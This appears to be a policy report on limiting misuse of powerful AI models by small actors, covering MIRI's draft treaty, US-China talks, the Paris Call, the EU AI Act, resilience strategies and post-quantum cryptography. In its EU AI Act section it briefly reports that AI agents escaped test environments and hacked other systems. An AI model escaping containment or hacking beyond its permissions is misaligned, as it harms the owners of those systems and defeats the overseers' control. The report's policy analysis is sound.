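In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much stricter proposal, a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its main purpose is to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities, not to prevent crime. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and would ban further training of finished models if it used more than 10^23 FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and inspectors would monitor its use. The draft would also ban some research, including work that would make compliance harder to verify.

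Inspectors could check much of this by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips they find in registered data centres, and by looking for large undeclared sites through their power use. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, then 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, less than many rapid chargers for electric cars, so their power use would be unlikely to stand out.

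Chips would be harder to count if they came from many manufacturers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind, however. Nvidia's records would not cover chips that Chinese companies made themselves, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

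At the rate used earlier, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100 chips could do about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second and would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would therefore make it hard for a small actor to train a large model today. But if better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, then four years from now the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about three weeks. The ban on research is meant to slow this trend, but it is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since a person can think of a better method without using any chips.

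The cluster could also perform 10^23 FLOP in about six months, which is a lot of computing for improving a finished model. If its owner used H200 chips, which are about as fast but have more memory, it could hold eight compressed copies of GLM-5.3. The treaty would stop companies from making better models for small actors to download, but it would not take away the models they already have or require a person with eight chips to register.

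The treaty would therefore protect against small actors mainly by stopping frontier development, which supplies most new abilities. That could protect people for years, whereas delaying the publication of weights would protect them for months. But it would also do far more harm to legitimate users, who would all lose whatever the banned models could have done for them. According to the draft, governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

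### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments made many announcements about AI in 2026. Few bind anyone, and their effects on small actors are mostly indirect.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What it does about small actors |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody | Governments can discuss misuse and warn each other |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Nobody | Nothing |
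| Paris Call | Nobody | Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards |
| White House Accord | Nobody; six companies volunteered | Companies check their own models more carefully |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer models in the EU | Developers of the largest models must reduce risks and protect weights |
| Framework proposed by the UN secretary-general | Nobody yet | Could set common standards for powerful models |

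The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, it went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. They restarted the talks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and small actors were the stated reason. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol of best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The official Chinese announcement did not describe the scope or content of the talks.

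In September the United States and China agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to create a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent later said that the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether incidents would include a criminal's use of a downloaded Chinese model or only accidents at companies.

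According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding could reduce the danger from the two countries' armies, but it does nothing about terrorists or criminals, who are not party to it.

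The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November, covers misuse more fully. Its text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes commitments to common ways of testing models for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons, faster alerts about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers acknowledge the risk from people who remove safeguards and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open weights. They do not say how dangerous a model would have to be for them to withhold it.

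The Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Call names nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The companies include Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts such models, so the Call covers some businesses that small actors rely on. But no Chinese developer signed, and neither did the American or Chinese government, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement. Judged by the weakest-country argument, the absence of Chinese developers matters more than the lack of penalties, because they publish the best open-weight models.

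The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by American companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps may improve the safeguards on their services and the security of their model weights. The accord does not affect Chinese developers or people who run downloaded models.

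The European Union has the only arrangement in the table with legal force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

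European law also applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, so the Commission could in principle act against a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The threat of fines might make the developer more careful before it publishes a model. After publication, the Commission could restrict further distribution in Europe but not elsewhere. The law's influence depends on how much a company earns in Europe, so it is weakest over a company that gives its models away and earns its money at home.

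António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants rules that cover everyone. On 23 November he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that military uses of AI were within reach of non-state armed groups. A year would be fast for diplomacy, but if open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by four to ten months, then before the framework is ready attackers will be able to download most of the abilities that were new when he spoke.

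Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke also proposed shared regional pools of chips for countries that have few. Such pools might help bring reluctant countries into an agreement. The nuclear treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the weapons, and an AI agreement could similarly offer access to shared chips in return for checks on who uses them. Nobody at the summit appears to have proposed this exchange, and the biggest developers would need other reasons to join.

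### Whether rivals share this interest

Supporters of an agreement argue that the United States and China both lose if a small group attacks a power grid or releases a pathogen. Zheng thinks this makes misuse by non-state actors easier to discuss than military or economic disputes. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University accepts that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but says their belief in AI's competitive value makes strong joint action very difficult.

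An invented example shows when a shared danger is enough to produce restraint. Suppose that publishing a powerful model is worth $10 billion to the country it comes from. Attackers who download it then do $12 billion of damage in each country, and a second published model of the same ability adds no further damage because attackers already have what they need. The result for one country is:

| | The other country withholds | The other country publishes |
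|---|---|---|
| **This country withholds** | $0 | −$12 billion |
| **This country publishes** | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |

Each government does best to withhold if it expects the other to withhold, and to publish if it expects the other to publish. A reliable agreement would help both. If the damage in each country were only $6 billion, publishing would be worth $4 billion whatever the other country did, so neither government would have a selfish reason to agree to a limit. Countries without AI companies would suffer the damage and get little of the benefit.

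Both governments have acted as if the second case were true. China's developers publish nearly all their models, partly to get companies in other countries to use them. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan said open models had "geostrategic value" and encouraged American companies to make them. But if Bessent wants to stop non-state actors from getting powerful models, it is hard to see how to do that while companies in both countries may publish them.

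The dispute is also about who writes the rules. Lawder of Reuters reported that Bessent said in May the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guidelines and then take them to the world. Bessent added that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. The same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models.

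Chips cause a similar conflict. The United States kept export controls out of its proposal for the incident channel, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Keeping the two apart may have made it easier to agree on the channel. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. In his view, slowing Chinese developers protects Americans, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American talk of safety is part of the competition.

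American politicians also disagree about the talks. Semafor found that some thought a dialogue could backfire, that even supporters were wary of trusting China, and that opinion did not divide neatly by party. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. But Xi has also supported open weights and has not offered to limit them.

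The two countries therefore share only a narrow interest. It has been enough for a channel between them and an exchange of testing methods, neither of which requires either country to give up much. It could probably also support warnings about particular criminals and joint work on safer open-weight models. The two governments would agree to limit the publication of weights only if each expected publication to do more damage at home than it was worth. A serious attack with a downloaded model could change their estimates, especially if the victims were in the country that had published it.

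## Is it better to build defences than to restrict access?

A government can strengthen its hospitals and power companies without waiting for other countries to agree, and the protection still works after attackers have downloaded a powerful model. Several researchers therefore want society to prepare for the spread of dangerous abilities instead of trying to prevent it indefinitely. The main problem with this approach is time, because open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. That is long enough for a typical company to install a software update but much too short to develop a vaccine or replace a government's encryption.

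### The case for resilience

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly see that an AI ability is coming and ends when attackers can get it. She suggests using the time to train infrastructure companies, build the newest models into widely used security software and plan how an economy would recover from a major attack. She also suggests preparing for biological attacks by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring diseases and developing drugs that work on many viruses. She offers these measures as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. Many of the measures don't involve AI, so her strategy doesn't depend on good models beating bad ones.

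Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe harm from AI as a chain of events. Developers create an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and further damage follows. Controls on chips and models act on the first two links. Bernardi and colleagues want more work on the later ones, and give examples for an attack on critical infrastructure:

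| Type of measure | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make people less able or willing to attack | International agreements on justice; better detection of intruders |
| Defend | Make an attack less likely to succeed | AI-assisted security; networks for sharing information |
| Remedy | Limit the damage from a successful attack | Spare capacity; rapid repair plans; compensation |

The paper doesn't assess how well the examples would work, but the effects of the three types of measure multiply. If measures halved the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the damage from each successful attack, the expected damage would fall to an eighth of its previous level.

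*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post that explains the paper, compares this with road safety. Deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of cars kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because cars had been common for decades before deaths began to fall, and drivers, unlike attackers, don't look for ways to defeat other people's protections.

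In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue against relying on restrictions. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could undo it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences in the meantime.

Several weak barriers can stop more attacks than one strong one. Suppose a single barrier stops 90% of attacks. One in ten gets through, and if the barrier fails, they all do. Four independent barriers that each stop only half of attacks let through one in 16, and if one of them fails, the other three still stop seven in eight. Real barriers are less independent than this. For example, a hospital that can't afford security staff probably also has old software and untested backups.

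Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet. Self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. The response was to build better defences rather than restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and tested software automatically, using free tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm. The precedent is weaker for biology, where one successful attack could do far more damage than any worm.

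### How much fits into four to seven months

The buffer has to be long enough for people to finish the work. Here are some past and planned times:

| Task | Time needed | With a four-month buffer | With a seven-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median company fixes a critical software flaw (2025) | 43 days | Over two months to spare | Over five months to spare |
| A Covid-19 vaccine goes from the virus's genetic sequence to British approval (2020) | 11 months | 7 months late | 4 months late |
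| New American rules on DNA orders take full effect (2026–27) | 11 months | 7 months late | 4 months late |
| Half the world's people get a first Covid-19 dose, counted from the sequence (2020–21) | 21 months | 17 months late | 14 months late |

The median of 43 days for fixing software flaws makes defenders look better than they are, because it probably covers only flaws that organisations did fix. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on an American government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. A longer buffer would not help organisations that never install the update.

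Verizon's figures also combine all kinds of organisation, and hospitals and utilities are probably slower than most to install fixes. An engineer who writes as jyn explains that updating critical systems often requires a visit to the equipment or a staged process that avoids interrupting the service. A fix for current software doesn't help a power company that still runs a version from 2012. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used.

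Developers need part of the buffer to write the fixes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws faster than people could verify, report and repair them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software by 22 May, about six weeks into the project, and the maintainers had fixed 97. At that rate, fixing the rest would take nearly two years. The true pace was probably faster, because many of the reports must have been recent. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought the number of fixes was so low that something was wrong with the data, and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details.

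Work on a vaccine for a new pathogen may not begin until the buffer is over. Before then, a country can buy masks, improve ventilation and keep factories ready to switch to a new product. A mask stockpile could be ready within months if manufacturers had spare capacity, so building one is a better use of a short buffer than most medical research.

Governments can also waste a buffer. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun. The United States then shelved its planned rules on DNA orders and took until November 2026 to replace them. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a reason for such delays. Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, local governments and businesses, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary government, but it also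 counts against their strategy, because governments that have neglected hospital security for decades may not fix it when given a few months' warning.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their response closely resembles what Toner recommends. They told the US government promptly, consulted it on what to disclose and restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. Both companies had planned to replace their own vulnerable encryption over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

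The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers. These machines may one day break much of today's encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to switch faster. Officials saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

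It is impossible to work out how long this buffer will last, because the companies are keeping the dates of their discoveries and their methods secret. If they finish at the end of June 2027, nearly seven months will have passed since the announcement, about the longest lag AISI measured for hacking, and more will have passed since the discoveries. But AISI counted from the release of a closed model, and these models had not been released, so defenders may have longer. However, a lag measured on hacking tasks may be a poor guide to research mathematics, and other researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find.

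Most organisations will need much longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives Google's target as 2029. A June 2026 executive order set deadlines for the American government, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) told agencies how to carry it out. Matishak and Martin report deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, while Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for finishing. Either way, the government planned to take years over a job that AI may have made urgent within months.

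GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that, as of September 2025, none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations, partly because they lacked experts and lists of where they used encryption. Agencies may have improved since then. Where equipment can't yet be replaced, the NSA suggests using stronger versions of some existing encryption methods as a stopgap.

Even a fast change of encryption protects only future messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If someone copies a patient's encrypted records in 2026, replacing the hospital's encryption in 2027 won't make that copy safe. Collecting data this way mostly benefits states, which can store huge amounts of it for years, but a criminal could also do it to a single victim.

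The new cryptography may need replacing too. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, though not enough for a practical attack, and said it was now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say the unpublished weaknesses are unrelated and don't affect the new standards. Otto reports that security specialists have concluded that systems should be built so their encryption is easy to replace. That would make the next replacement quicker, whichever method fails.

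The case shows that developers can warn defenders before an ability spreads. It is too early to know whether the warning came soon enough. Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are or whether the advice is adequate. The post-quantum research posed no practical danger, so Anthropic could show its results to outside cryptographers and the government first and then publish them for everyone to examine.

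### When the buffer is too short

Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail, because a buffer might be so short, or the necessary changes so difficult, that attacks using AI do huge damage. If AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also worries that someone could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would give defenders almost no warning. Z.ai's gains from further training of an existing base model show that large improvements of this kind can come within two months.

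Supporters of nonproliferation reply that some threats are impossible to prepare for. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a blog post by someone working on the spread of AI, responds to Toner by arguing that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, while an attacker can concentrate on whatever defenders have neglected. Releasing two pathogens at once, for example, would be much cheaper than preparing for two pandemics. Even if a country could defend against ordinary pathogens, its monitoring and antibiotics might fail against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules.

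The claim that the cost of defence grows exponentially with the number of threats is doubtful. Ten threats can occur in 1,023 combinations, but the cost would grow that fast only if each combination needed its own defence. A mask works against many airborne pathogens, and a hospital that can run without its computers can keep running whatever made them fail.

A stronger argument for restricting access is that attackers can choose whichever threat a country is not ready for. If a country has a 95% chance of being ready for each of ten independent threats, it has only a 60% chance of being ready for all ten. But restriction has the same difficulty, because it fails if any one capable developer publishes a model. Prevention is clearly better where defence might be impossible, as with mirror life, but governments could restrict that research and its materials without restricting AI in general.

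### What strict control would cost

Bostrom's essay on the vulnerable world shows how far permanent prevention might have to go. He considers slowing dangerous technologies and reducing the number of people with destructive motives, but doubts that either could be complete enough. If anyone could make a city-destroying weapon, the world would need preventive policing able to catch almost anyone who began to make one. It would also need effective global governance to stop governments from endangering each other.

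Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send recordings to an AI, which would alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He suggests that a sufficiently vulnerable world might need this, and recognises that a despotic government could use it to stay in power.

Mass surveillance would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people planned a catastrophic attack, and that a system flagged all of them, along with one innocent person in 1,000 each year. It would flag about 8 million innocent people a year, or 1,000 for every real attacker. The police would have to investigate everyone flagged or accept that some attackers would get through.

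Controls limited to AI would be much less invasive at first, but inspectors would have to watch more people as training needed fewer chips. To find out what people were running, they would already have to watch private homes. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, runs on equipment that costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to jyn. jyn expected it to be about as good at hacking as the full model or a little worse, though nobody had measured this. Some of these machines are ordinary desktop computers with a lot of memory, and limits on memory would affect everyone who buys a computer.

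Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three signs of an extraordinary restriction: it acts on harm that has been predicted but not demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making laws. They warn that a government that begins by restricting chips may go on to license models and control what researchers publish, and that other technologies will later seem to need similar powers. They ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

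The paper's own history shows that governments sometimes stop short of broad restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have banned anyone from putting bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. But according to the paper, terrorism with dynamite a century earlier helped to bring about the federal government's lasting surveillance powers.

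Access controls also give companies power. By choosing who can use its best model, a developer decides which hospitals, banks and software projects can search their own systems for flaws first. Anthropic's programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but that still left out most countries.

Poorer countries are likely to bear much of the burden of restricting access. They have few companies that could train their own models, so they depend on imported chips, foreign services or free downloads. The American rule of November 2026 already requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia and Brazil. If governments also stopped the release of open-weight models, a hospital in either country could lose an affordable tool because of attackers elsewhere.

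Relying on defence can also be unfair. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine. If rich countries allow dangerous models to spread and protect only themselves, poorer countries will be exposed to the models and to attacks that use them, without the defences.

### Whether concentrated power is the lesser danger

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* accepts that strict control would concentrate power but argues that this may be tolerable. Its author assumes that AI far more capable than people will make it possible to design cheap weapons with no adequate defence. Threats of retaliation can't keep the peace once many people have such weapons. A central authority, probably the United States and China together, would therefore have to get this AI first and keep everyone else from building it. The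 public could still use AI for medicine and other work, but only in forms the authority had checked.

The author thinks most people could live well under this arrangement. AI would produce so much wealth that a few leaders with even a slight wish to help others could support everyone at little cost to themselves. Less generous leaders would hesitate to overpower them, because the generous ones would also have terrible weapons. The author compares this with North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter an attack by the United States, which has a far stronger army.

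A reader's reply to the post draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. North Korea's government can threaten foreign powers, but its citizens can't threaten their government, and they live under brutal oppression. In the reader's view, leaders may slightly wish to help others, but many wish more strongly to dominate them. The reader argues that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that people who can't threaten the powerful will eventually lose their comforts as well as their freedom.

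The reader is right that generosity is a weak protection against rulers whom nobody can remove, but the reader's support for cheap weapons that favour attackers is much harder to defend. Unlike a rifle aimed at an oppressor, a pandemic would kill mostly people who had oppressed nobody. Citizens also restrain governments through elections, courts and strikes, which they could lose if an attack frightened the public into accepting emergency rule.

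The argument for concentrating control of advanced AI depends on many weapons being cheap, catastrophic, impossible to defend against and possible to make without scarce ingredients. If only a few weapons meet all these conditions, governments can control the relevant laboratories and materials and leave most AI alone. Cyberattacks haven't met them so far, since basic good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC studied in 2026. An engineered pathogen comes closer, but an attacker still needs materials and laboratory work. So the present evidence doesn't justify giving one or two governments permanent control of advanced AI, especially if Amodei is right that large actors seizing power are the greater danger.

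### Using restrictions to buy time

Temporary restrictions are easier to justify, and they can support better defences. If defenders need T months to prepare and the buffer lasts B months, they are exposed for T − B months, or not at all if B is larger. The table compares two ways of improving on a five-month buffer:

| Preparation needed | Exposed with a five-month buffer | Exposed if restrictions add three months | Exposed if preparation is twice as fast |
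|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 1 month | None | None |
| 12 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 42 months | 37 months | 34 months | 16 months |

Three extra months matter most to an organisation that has nearly finished preparing. They make little difference to a job that takes years, such as replacing a government's encryption, where faster preparation helps much more. An organisation that learns to install fixes quickly can also do so again for the next threat, while a restriction has to be renewed with each new AI ability.

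The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Toner supports keeping frontier models private for a while. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, protect American models from theft and let defenders prepare, and she thinks they would be more convincing if they said so.

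She would also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example through trials of how much models help novices. If a company can tell six months before release that its next model will be good at attacking hospital software, hospitals could gain as much time to prepare as they would from six months of restricted access, without anyone losing the use of a model.

Some measures belong to both strategies. Like nonproliferation, DNA screening denies attackers something they need, but it doesn't restrict access to AI models, and Bernardi and colleagues would count it as avoidance.

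Restrictions work best as part of a defence when they are temporary and leave defenders with access. jyn would let approved organisations use the best closed models, because banning those models would deprive defenders of their strongest tool. jyn would spend public money mainly on installing fixes, with legal deadlines and special help for hospitals and local governments. jyn criticises a current American executive order as unfunded and voluntary. jyn also wants software makers to measure the time from the first report of a flaw until users have the fix. With those figures, a developer holding back a model could base the delay on how quickly people are installing fixes, instead of setting a fixed period beforehand, such as Z.ai's two weeks.
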